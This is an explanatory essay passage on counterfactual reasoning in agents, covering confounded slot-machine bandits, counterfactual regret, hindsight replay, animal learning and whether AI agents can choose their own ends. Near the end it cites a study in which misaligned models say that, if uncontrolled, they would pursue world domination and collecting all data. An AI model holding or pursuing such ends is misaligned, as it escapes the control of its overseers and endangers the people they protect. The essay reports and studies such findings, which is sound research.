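An average score would not be enough to judge the result. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of answers right across the first four versions of many such problems. If the model is unstable and its mistakes are scattered at random, it will get all four versions right on only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the problems. If it has trouble with certain problems and fails them regardless of wording, it will get all four versions right on 90 percent.

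Grimaldi proposes the test but reports no results from it. The studies of causal reasoning in language models that the article cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't establish what the models of late 2026 are unable to do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that a poorly designed interface can make a model look less capable than it is, and that small fixes sometimes bring large gains. A model that fails a reworded question may therefore still have the ability to answer it, but that ability is unreliable if renaming the corridors is enough to make the model fail.

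Grimaldi also argues more generally that models learn from statistical patterns in text, and that patterns of association do not establish what an intervention would do. This is true of the dispatcher's log, but other texts describe interventions directly. A repair manual explains what will happen if someone closes a valve, and a report of an experiment describes what happened when someone did. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly describes human texts as products of control, full of solutions and corrections that would be hard to rediscover. A model can learn many answers about interventions by reading such texts. Whether it can work out answers for a mechanism that nobody has described is a harder question.

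Success at software tasks suggests that trained networks can often consider alternatives before they act. As of late 2026, agents built on language models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. It is hard to see how they could do this without repeatedly working out what a change to unfamiliar code would do. Grimaldi's claim concerns models that only handle text, so it does not strictly cover these agents, which can run the code and see what happens.

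The same access makes success at software tasks weaker evidence that an agent can reason about counterfactuals. Suppose a test failed yesterday and the agent wants to know whether it would have passed without a certain change. If the program behaves the same way each time, the agent can find out by restoring yesterday's version, leaving out the change and running the test again. The stuck robot can't run such an experiment, because it can't restore yesterday's crowd. So an agent might do excellent work on software for a whole day and still answer the questions in the table badly.

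An agent can pursue a goal without being able to answer questions about counterfactuals. The Sokoban network is an example, since it solves its puzzles but can't answer questions in words at all. However, it does represent routes that it goes on to reject, so it doesn't show that an agent can pursue a goal without representing alternatives.

The skill is probably not sufficient either. A model could answer correctly that the long corridor would have been better and still take the short one again on the next trip, perhaps because its training rewarded its answers and driving separately. The chess network does something similar without words when it gives a higher rating to the position after the winning move but plays a different move. Researchers could test whether a robot's answers and choices use the same information by altering its activations for the long corridor and checking whether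 both change.

### Shallow responses and what they add up to

*Where's the Plan?* and the chess studies look for one mechanism at a time, and some people think a model consists entirely of such mechanisms. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a forum post from March 2026, describes a language model as a huge collection of short routines. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so on this view the model mostly selects a routine that suits the situation and applies it. The routines can build on one another's output. The post uses this to explain how models can be so capable without relentlessly searching for the best way to reach a goal. It notes that on hard problems, models often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to devise a complicated new one.

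*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states a version of its theory that is easier to test, in which models can do only tasks that closely resemble ones they trained on. If so, the rarity of a task should matter more for models than for people. One could compare how much worse models and people play when they switch from chess to "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. The test needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on the result, because otherwise one can explain any success by saying the training data must have contained something similar.

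*Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) answered earlier views of this type by citing evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. A reader of the forum post objected that simple circuits can combine to form almost any program, so the whole is not limited by how shallow each part is. Others added that people also rely mostly on learned patterns.

There is also a dispute about how much information a model can carry from one word to the next. The post's author suspects that general search would be difficult for a model that passes on only one word at a time, about ten bits of information. Readers pointed out that a model can also use the activations it computed for earlier words, which hold far more. The author concedes that long written reasoning allows vastly more sequential steps, and has not yet worked out how this affects the argument.

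The Sokoban network supports the objection about combining circuits. Each of its operations is very shallow: it extends a route by one square, passes a negative value back by one square, or suppresses a rival route. The network runs through its three layers three times per move, and over several moves these operations combine into a search that abandons dead ends. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, which a table of stored solutions would not have contained, by multiplying the strength of its route-extending connections by 1.4.

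A language model could compare the two corridors in much the same way, using written reasoning for the repetition. In one shallow response it would recall how often the short corridor works, in another it would recall how often the long one works, and in a third it would pick the larger number.

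## When does asking what would have happened improve later action?

To choose a route tomorrow, the robot only needs to know how often each corridor works, and it will eventually learn that from ordinary trips. Asking how yesterday's trip would have gone by the other route therefore helps only if it gives the robot better estimates, or the same estimates sooner.

### Slot machines that pay against impulse

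*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a case where a counterfactual seems to give better estimates. A casino has two slot machines. Which one attracts a gambler depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and the four combinations are equally common. The gamblers don't know what draws them to a machine, but the casino does, and it has set each machine to pay least to the people it attracts.

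| Gambler | Lights | Machine that attracts them | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their impulse win 15 percent of the time, the average of the fourth column. Those who toss a coin win 30 percent, because each machine pays 0.30 on average across the four combinations. Those who always go against their impulse win 45 percent.

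The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time. Inspectors send gamblers to a machine at random and find that both machines pay exactly 30 percent. This correctly answers the interventional question of how often each machine pays when somebody is sent to it, but it gives no reason to prefer either machine. Experimenters randomise to stop hidden factors, here drink and lights, from influencing the choice. But the inspectors also ignore the gambler's impulse, which is the only available clue to those factors.

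In an example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, a gambler drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Machine 2 would pay 0.50 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, an average of 0.45, while machine 1 would average 0.15. The three researchers therefore propose that an agent should notice what it intends to do, ask how each option would turn out for someone with that intention, and then choose.

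The gambler can work out the 0.45 without seeing the table. Half of the people the inspectors send to machine 2 would have played it anyway, and they win 15 percent of the time. For the overall rate to be 30 percent, the other half must win 45 percent of the time. With three machines, this subtraction would leave two unknown rates, so someone would have to run a different experiment, asking each gambler which machine they are about to play before assigning them one at random.

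In simulations of 1,000 games, a standard learning program that ignored the impulse won about 150 fewer games than a player who could see the hidden factors, which is the expected difference between winning 30 and 45 percent of the time. A program that treated the impulse as one more piece of information won 11 fewer than that player, and the program that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl designed won about 1 fewer. Only their program used records of how ordinary gamblers had done, so the last two figures are not a fair comparison.

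The example also works when the payouts are unequal. In a second casino, machine 1 pays out more often among ordinary gamblers (40 against 15 percent), but machine 2 pays out more often in a randomised experiment (37.5 against 35 percent). A gambler who goes against their impulse still does best, winning 45 percent of the time.

### An intention as evidence

The chance that machine 2 would pay a gambler who was about to play machine 1 is a counterfactual, the top rung of Pearl's ladder, because it combines one choice with the result of another. But the gambler asks about it before playing, when there is no result yet.

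A reviewer quoted in NIPS's published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* objected that if one can observe the agent's impulse, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, the standard name for a repeated choice in which the agent first receives some information about its situation. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that contextual-bandit methods solve the problem if they treat the intention as context, and called this the essence of their proposal. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still distinguishes intentions from ordinary context, because an agent that lets a coin decide may never form an intention to record, which is a good reason to design the experiment differently. Once the agent has recorded its intention, it can ask how likely it is to win by playing machine 2 given that it feels drawn to machine 1, which is an ordinary forward-looking question.

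The same introduction proves that the best policy that takes intentions into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores them. The two do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the intention and the result. The introduction also extends the proof to sequences of decisions.

The intention can also be somebody else's. The dispatcher's log misled the robot because the dispatcher could see the short corridor on camera. Suppose the robot, still without a camera, asks the dispatcher before each trip which corridor they would take, and follows the answer. The dispatcher chooses the short corridor on 58 percent of trips, and it is clear on 93 percent of those, so the robot can now rely on the log's figure. On the other trips the robot takes the long corridor, which works 80 percent of the time if the blockages are independent. Overall, the robot arrives on time on about 88 percent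 of trips, compared with 80 percent if it always takes the long corridor.

The drawback is that the robot can no longer work alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that can consult a person only part of the time. In its simulation, an agent that could consult a person 10 percent of the time gained little, while one that could 90 percent of the time did almost as well as one that always could.

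### How common such cases are

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl think the most sensible assumption is that practical problems involve hidden factors of this kind. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that these factors can arise when an agent learns from somebody else's actions, but not when it learns from its own, because it has access to whatever its own choices depend on.

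In one example, a coach watches players who are close to the goal. Half of the players are injured, but the coach can't see the injuries. Only healthy players shoot, and they score half the time, so the coach sees half of all shots go in. If the coach ordered everyone to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would go in, because the injured players would all miss. The players know whether they are injured, so they can learn from experience without being misled.

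*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) gives a more general criterion: whether the learner has all the information used by the policy that generated the data. The gamblers are unusual because they learn from their own choices but don't know what drives those choices. People are probably often in that position. A robot could be too, if its steering reacted to crowd noise while its learning program recorded only the route, but its engineers could fix this by recording the noise. The lesson from the casino is therefore likely to matter most for machines that learn from records of human decisions.

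Even then, collecting the necessary data may be impossible. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical. An experimenter may then not be able to learn how a treatment would work for people who intended to refuse it.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, examine which other counterfactual quantities physical experiments can measure. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study agents that can give different parts of a system different versions of the same input, as when two assessors see different versions of one job application. Their method removes options that cannot be better than the ones it keeps, so the agent has fewer to explore. They also warn that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined without being available to an experimenter.

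### Separating luck from the effect of an action

Schulte and Poupart distinguish "what-if" questions, which ask what would have happened under a different action, from "hindsight" questions, which also take the actual result into account. An agent that learns from its own actions can answer what-if questions using ordinary conditional probabilities. It generally can't answer hindsight questions that way, but having those answers can help it learn faster.

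Suppose the short corridor takes the robot 10 minutes and the long one 12, and on half of all days congestion adds 20 minutes to both. If the robot tries each corridor once, on different days, there is a one in four chance that only the short trip will meet congestion, which makes the short corridor seem 18 minutes slower. There is an equal chance that only the long trip will, which makes the short corridor seem 22 minutes faster. But if the robot can work out how long each trip would have taken by the other corridor in the same congestion, it will find a difference of 2 minutes every time. Separate trips also give an average difference of 2 minutes, but the robot may need many of them to discover it.

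In the training method that Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Look Back*, the agent acts, and a model then estimates what other actions would have led to if chance events had turned out the same way. The method makes the agent's action more likely if it did better than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues proved that, with exact counterfactuals, this changes the policy in the right direction on average.

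The counterfactuals don't have to be true to be useful for this purpose. Kim and colleagues also proved that the average effect on the policy is the same for any structural causal model that predicts the results of each action correctly. If a robot trained with a model that had the right success rate for each corridor but was wrong about how blockages in the two are related, it would still learn the right policy on average, though perhaps more slowly.

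Comparing actions under the same chance conditions helps most when those conditions affect every action in much the same way, as the congestion does. If congestion in one corridor meant that the other was clear, comparing the two corridors on the same day could make the results noisier.

Editing what happened may also be easier for a model than generating a new future. Kim and colleagues tested this in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. An ordinary model must predict the coming obstacles, while the counterfactual model keeps those that appeared and changes only the dinosaur's movement. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 percent for those trained with an ordinary model. But the ordinary model's figure varied by about 14 points across 15 training runs, so a few very bad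 runs probably explain much of the difference. Both methods compare alternatives only during training, and the finished agent chooses its move from the current image.

### Regret in poker

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, trains a program by having it play against itself. At each point where a player must act, the method calculates how much each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. It subtracts what the player's current strategy earns there and adds the difference, called regret, to a running total for that action. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.

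Suppose a player can fold, call or raise, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that play always reaches this point.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: earnings | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 1: regret (current strategy earns 1) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Round 2: earnings, after the opponent adapts | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Round 2: regret (current strategy earns 0) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
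| Total regret | −3 | 2 | 2 |

After the first round, only raising has a positive total, so the player raises in the second. After the second, calling and raising have equal totals, so the player chooses each with probability one half in the third. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit. Programs based on this method have beaten leading professionals at poker.

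The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision by the probability that the cards and the opponent would lead to that point if the player were trying to get there. In Pearl's terms, the basic method is interventional, because it averages over all the cards rather than starting from a hand that somebody has played. Some faster versions deal one hand at random and compare the player's options with the same cards, which is closer to a counterfactual. In either case, the program makes these comparisons during training. The finished strategy can be a table of probabilities that the program looks up, although some of the strongest poker programs also search ahead during play.

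### Turning a failure into a success

Suppose the robot sets out for room 12 and ends up in room 14. With ordinary Q-learning, the trip counts as a failure and the robot learns little about how to reach either room. Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, stores the trip a second time as though the goal had been room 14, then recalculates the reward and updates the agent in the usual way.

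If the robot's estimates all start at 0 and it corrects half of each error, its estimate for the last turn stays at 0 when the goal is room 12. When the goal is room 14, the relabelled trip earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for the same turn rises to 0.5. The next time somebody sends the robot to room 14, its estimates already favour that turn. In the original experiments, the only feedback a simulated robot arm received was whether it had succeeded. It learned to push, slide and pick up objects with relabelling, but mostly failed without it.

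Relabelling is a very limited kind of counterfactual reasoning. It supposes a different goal but keeps the actions and their results as they were. The robot did reach room 14, so the training procedure only checks whether the trip would have counted as a success if room 14 had been the goal. It does not predict what would have happened on another route or what the robot would have done with that goal.

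Relabeling each training trip as if the place it reached had been its goal can mislead the agent when chance affects the outcome. Suppose ten trips through the short corridor had other goals, and six reached the far end while trolleys stopped the other four. After relabeling, the far end is the goal of six successes and no failures, so the corridor appears perfectly reliable even though it works only 60 percent of the time. To correct this, the agent also needs records of trips that aimed for the far end and failed.

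### Learning from the option not taken

Animals also learn from options they did not choose. In 2009 Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt reported an experiment in which monkeys picked one of several targets and then saw the rewards behind the others. The missed rewards influenced the monkeys' next choices, and some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, responded to them. Hiroshi Abe and Daeyeol Lee found in 2011 that monkeys playing rock-paper-scissors against a computer learned from the reward they would have received for the winning move.

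This didn't require the monkeys to imagine anything, because the experimenters showed them the rewards they had missed. A Q-learning agent could do the same by updating its estimates for every option whose result it saw.

In 2014 Adam Steiner and David Redish described rats that ran between four feeding places, where a tone signalled how long the wait for food would be. When a rat skipped a short wait and then met a long one at the next place, it was more likely to look back, and its brain activity resembled the pattern for the place it had just left. It was also more willing to accept the long wait. The rats therefore seem to represent a missed opportunity, which differs from the forward simulation seen in rats at a fork. But accepting a long wait after missing a short one is not obviously an improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence that looking back helps rats choose better.

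People often think "if only" after something goes wrong. In an example from Byrne, a student who has failed an exam thinks that they would have passed if they had socialised less, and resolves to do so next semester. Byrne suggests that such thoughts help people identify causes and may be a key way of learning to prevent bad outcomes. Rachel Smallman and Neal Roese tested part of this idea in 2009 and found that people who had just considered what they could have done differently were quicker to report that they intended to do it in future.

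An intention is useful only if the student is right about the cause and next semester is similar enough to the last one. If the student failed because of an illness on the day of the exam, socialising less may make no difference. John Petrocelli and colleagues found in 2013 that counterfactual thoughts can even hinder learning. In a game where people repeatedly chose between stocks, those prompted to think about what might have been did worse. The fact that someone would have made more money with the other stock last year is no reason to buy it now if luck made the difference.

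## Can an artificial system choose its own ends without hypothetical reasoning?

The student who resolves to socialise less already wants to pass the exam, and the poker program already has a measure of winning. Counterfactual reasoning only helps them pursue those ends. An artificial system might also choose its own ends, but people use that description for at least four different things.

When the delivery robot's battery runs low and it stops delivering to head for the charger, it switches between two drives that its designers built in. When it finds room 12 locked and sets itself the goal of fetching the key card, it derives that goal from the goal of delivering the parcel. If it started keeping the corridors clear, although nobody asked it to and no delivery depends on it, it would be generating a new goal. If it considered whether clear corridors are worth pursuing for their own sake,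 and kept or abandoned that end as a result, it would be endorsing or revising a final goal, meaning one that it does not pursue merely as a means to another.

### Can anyone reason about ends?

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor takes the goal of healing for granted and deliberates only about how to achieve it. On this view, the robot can work out that it needs the key card, but it cannot reason its way to the goal of clear corridors unless they serve some other end.

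David Hume argued for a similar limit in the eighteenth century. In his example, a man says that he exercises to stay healthy and that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Hume thought that reason can remove a desire by exposing a false belief behind it, such as the belief that a certain medicine works. But he thought that reason alone can't produce a final end or show that one is mistaken.

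Harry Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires helps explain what endorsing an end might involve. He contrasts a drug addict who wants not to act on his craving with one who doesn't care which desire he acts on. The robot that heads for the charger resembles the second addict, because it acts on whichever drive is stronger. To endorse clear corridors as a goal, it would need an attitude towards that goal. Frankfurt's idea doesn't settle where this attitude would come from, and one can ask Hume's question about the attitude too.

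In the 1990s, Henry Richardson argued that people do reason about final ends, by making vague ones specific. "Keep the corridors clear" doesn't determine whether a wheelchair parked for two minutes is an obstruction. If the robot decides that "clear" means leaving room for a person to pass, it has a more specific end, which is not a means to the vague one. Aristotle's doctor may likewise have to decide whether healing a dying patient means prolonging life or relieving pain. A natural way to test such a decision is to apply it to imagined cases, such as a bed left in the corridor during a fire. This is hypothetical reasoning about what the end would require, rather than about what an action would cause.

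### Switching between drives

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, distinguish agents that have goals from autonomous agents that generate them. They define agents so broadly that a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's goal, and is otherwise an object. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which can give rise to goals but are not themselves states of affairs to achieve. Greed, for example, might lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Their example of a potentially autonomous agent is a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it can generate the goal of recharging when its power is low or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

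In the simplest model in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998), each motivation has a strength and the strongest one takes control. Suppose a robot's achievement motivation stays at 5, while its hunger starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each hour of work. The robot fits tyres for five hours, then hunger overtakes achievement and it goes to recharge. It compares the two current strengths and doesn't predict what would happen if it kept working. Whoever chose the numbers needed some idea of how long the battery lasts, so information about outcomes is implicit in them.

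Prediction can still improve the switch. *R-HTN* (2026) distinguishes a planning agent that notices it is in a forbidden "red zone" from one that simulates its plan to check whether it will enter one. An agent can also repair its plan to reach the user's goal without entering the zone. A robot that could predict its battery level would recharge before an unusually long delivery, while one that only compared strengths might stop halfway.

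In Luck and d'Inverno's fuller design, the agent chooses from a store of known goals and doesn't invent new ones. A function scores every set of goals by how well achieving it would serve the agent's motivations, and the agent adopts the set with the highest score. A similar function selects goals to drop. The design doesn't specify where the scores come from, so the agent could look them up or simulate the results.

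### Goals that serve other goals

Research on goal-driven autonomy deals with goals that an agent forms when something unexpected happens. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented such an agent, called ARTUE, in 2010. In a typical example, a convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. The agent handles this in three steps:

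1. It detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes.
2. It looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a goal in response, such as returning to port, or holding the convoy while an escort identifies the vessel.

The agent needs a prediction to notice the discrepancy and must consider possible causes to explain it. But a stored rule such as "identify any vessel that may be hostile" could supply the new goal without the agent comparing outcomes. The agent also has to decide which surprises matter, and that depends on ends that somebody already has. Loud music is a problem if a roommate is studying for an exam but not if she is doing her laundry. The convoy's new goal likewise serves an existing end, its safe arrival.

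A system that simulates well may not need a separate step for forming goals. In another navy simulation, a ship's planner modeled what adversaries might do and how it could stop them. The ship began to patrol around the cargo ships, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) reports a principle from Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues, under which an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve one it already has. An agent that always followed this principle could adopt any number of subgoals but never a new final end.

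*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) shows how a system can derive such goals by formal inference. The system uses Non-Axiomatic Logic, which is designed for reasoning with limited knowledge and computing power. If it has the goal C and believes that A leads to C, it derives the goal A, much as in Kenny's account of practical reasoning. Each belief has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. A belief that held on nine occasions out of ten would have a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. These numbers help determine how strongly the system pursues the derived goal.

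Xu found that this method goes wrong if designers express "avoid pain" as the goal "no pain". Suppose the system usually observes no pain when it presses a button (frequency 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on often leads to pain (0.7). The system infers that it should press the button, since "no pain" usually follows. It presses pointlessly when the light is off, and may also press when the light is on, because 0.9 outweighs 0.7.

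Xu gives the system anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If pain is an anti-goal and pressing the button under the light leads to pain, then pressing it under the light becomes an anti-goal too, and the system does nothing. To infer that pressing a button prevents pain, the system has to contrast two courses of action, believing that no pain follows if it presses the button under the light and that pain follows if it doesn't. In a small test, the system learned these links during 80 steps that included random presses, then avoided nearly all further pain. But Xu supplied food as the top-level goal and pain as the top-level anti-goal, and leaves how a system acquires its motivations to future work.

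Xu's system reasons explicitly, but an agent can derive a subgoal by much simpler means. A robot with the stored instruction "if the door is locked, fetch the key card" can adopt the right subgoal without predicting anything. It needs inference or simulation when it has no suitable stored instruction, for example if the card is missing and it has to work out that a cleaner could open the door.

### Practising what one is getting better at

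Some artificial agents set goals for themselves in order to practise. They commonly choose among these goals by learning progress, which is how much the agent has recently improved at each. Suppose the delivery robot has three practice goals. It chooses each goal with probability proportional to its recent improvement at that goal 85 percent of the time, and chooses at random otherwise.

| Practice goal | Success in the previous ten tries | Success in the latest ten tries | Improvement | Chance of choosing it next |
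|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn round on the spot | 90% | 100% | 10 points | 22% |
| Push a trolley aside | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 73% |
| Get up the stairs | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 5% |

The robot mostly practises pushing trolleys, because it can already turn round and is making no progress on the stairs. Later, its success with trolleys levels off at 90 percent, and somebody puts a ramp over the stairs. If the robot then climbs them on three of its next ten tries while the other two goals show no improvement, its chance of choosing the stairs rises to 90 percent.

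The robot chooses what to practice without simulating outcomes. Its record of past improvement roughly indicates where practice will help, but it can be slow to reflect changes. While the robot picks the stairs only 5 percent of the time, it needs about 200 choices to attempt them ten times. A robot that could work out what a ramp does could change its practice goal as soon as it was told about the ramp.

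If the robot chose the goal at which it most often succeeded, it would turn on the spot forever. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models. On each turn, people and models chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. The 175 people tended to learn recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people did, largely by repeating potions they had already solved, although nobody had offered them a reward for doing so. Their scores fell in a surprise test on all six potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes.

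The robot also needs a source for its list of practice goals. It could add any place it reaches by accident, so that ending up in room 14 by mistake makes "get to room 14" a possible goal. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* proposes another source. Its agents start with only rules to follow, discover goals that their behaviour seems to serve, and then shape their later behaviour to fit those goals. A robot whose rules make it nudge trolleys to the wall might discover that it has been keeping the corridors clear, and adopt that as a goal.

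A goal of this kind describes a situation other than the present one, so the robot has to represent an alternative. But it can add a room to a list, or pick one by its record of improvement, without working out what would follow from that alternative. The designers chose the robot's drive to improve, and one could object that this was the real choice, but they need not have thought of room 14.

### Language models with nothing to do

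In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six language models a memory, a way to message a human operator, and permission to choose what to do. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agent carried out a project in seven runs, ran experiments on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. The prompt gave the agents some direction by describing them as designed for "continuous exploration" and telling them to choose what to explore.

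Some of the agents reasoned hypothetically to pursue the ends they had chosen. One o3 agent designed an algorithm inspired by ants, mentally ran through the code because it had no way to execute it, and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead.

Other agents did very little unless they were given a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models, most of them small or more than a year old, in simulated workplaces such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files contained problems that the agents could solve. In 1,800 runs with prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the files 97 percent of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 percent of runs. When the prompt gave them an explicit task, they produced something in 86 percent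 of runs.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction but could not ask for one, so some of the inactive agents may have been waiting. The models that most often mentioned the problems in the files worked on them least often. This fits Hume's view, since they could describe what needed doing without making it their goal.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 that each spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Each agent had a body, twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and files for its notes. It had no task, but one of the files described it as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and spelled out words. One agent made a picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It chose each subject by checking a list of what it had already made and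 picking something new. This method requires a memory and some ideas for pictures, but it doesn't require predicting how each picture would turn out.

The agents often used predictions once they had a goal. One noticed that a block travelled unusually far when thrown during a jump, and proposed that the thrower's speed carried over to the block. It predicted that a throw made while falling would travel less far, tested this, and was right. So these agents may have needed more hypothetical reasoning to pursue their ends than to choose them.

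### Whose ends are they?

Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, found similar evidence when they told a small model to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for checking square numbers, all of which are common exercises in training data. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again.

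Training can also change which ends a model names. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that had become misaligned through extra training said that, if nobody controlled them, they would pursue ends such as world domination and collecting all data. A model may name an end without pursuing it. But if different training examples would have led the model to name a different end, one might conclude that it didn't choose the end it named.

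By that standard, people don't choose their ends either, since someone with a different upbringing would probably have wanted different things. List (2024) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that shaped our preferences. Judges hold people responsible without asking whether those people controlled how their character formed. List instead asks whether a system acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions.

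Cloos and colleagues answer the training objection more directly. They argue that their agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and what they learned there proved useful later. When asked to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, agents with notes from their 30 hours averaged 10.3, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes. This is good evidence that the agents gained new knowledge, but weaker evidence that their ends were new, since bowling and spelling one's name are familiar human pastimes.

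Whether an end is an agent's own may depend more on what caused it than on whether it was caused at all. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) holds that what an agent does is its own if it relates back to what the agent has learned and experienced. For example, it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Dung similarly holds that a highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it.

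On this view, the philosophising of Claude Opus 4.1 looks more like an involuntary trait, such as shedding hair, than an end of its own, because every run of the model did it. The island agents have a better claim to their ends, because they started out identical and developed different pursuits. One agent made all the pictures, and it was also the only one that never learned to jump onto the platforms the others climbed. But an agent can have an end with the right history without having considered whether to keep it.

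### Giving up an end for a reason

A system's final ends can change without any reasoning. Luck and d'Inverno cite Aaron Sloman's remark that a subgoal sometimes becomes an end because the agent has lost the information about why it adopted it. Suppose the robot clears corridors to speed up its deliveries, and somebody deletes the record that connects the two. It may go on clearing corridors after the deliveries stop, having acquired a new final end without endorsing it.

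The robot could also have a rule to drop any end that leads to three complaints. It would respond to experience, but it still wouldn't consider whether the end was worth having. To do that, it would have to treat the end as one it might not have. It could ask, for example, whether it would still want clear corridors if they made no difference to anybody. If not, it wants them only as a means. Answering this requires a supposition, although the robot doesn't have to put it into words or apply formal rules.

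To decide whether to keep an end, a robot needs both predictions of the outcomes and a standard for judging them. Suppose its end is to keep corridors clear, and it expects 20 hours of clear corridors a day if it keeps that end and 12 if it gives it up. If this is its only end, it will keep it, and the same reasoning would protect almost any other end. To find a reason to give it up, the robot would need another end that conflicts with it, a desire about which ends to have, or, as Richardson suggests, a sense of how its ends fit together.

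One of the island agents came close to reasoning in Richardson's way. It had celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", but when it checked, it found that it had recaptured the blocks too quickly for the catches to be genuine. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. In effect, it worked out what juggling required and made its goal more specific. But it kept the goal of juggling, so it did not give up a final end for a reason.

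The four kinds of selection therefore need different amounts of hypothetical reasoning:

| Kind of selection | The least that is enough | What more reasoning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between built-in drives | Information about outcomes that is implicit in the strengths of the drives | Simulation lets the system act before a need becomes urgent |
| Deriving a subgoal | A stored link between a goal and a means | Simulation or formal inference can find means that nobody stored |
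| Generating a new goal | A representation of a situation that is not present, and some way of picking it | Simulation can rule out goals that are impossible or harmful |
| Endorsing or revising a final goal for a reason | Supposing that the end, or the case to which it applies, were different | Explicit reasoning lets the system, and other people, examine its reasons |

The last row holds only if endorsement must be "for a reason". If a favourable attitude towards one's own goal is enough, a designer could build that attitude in as well, and the robot would not have to suppose anything.
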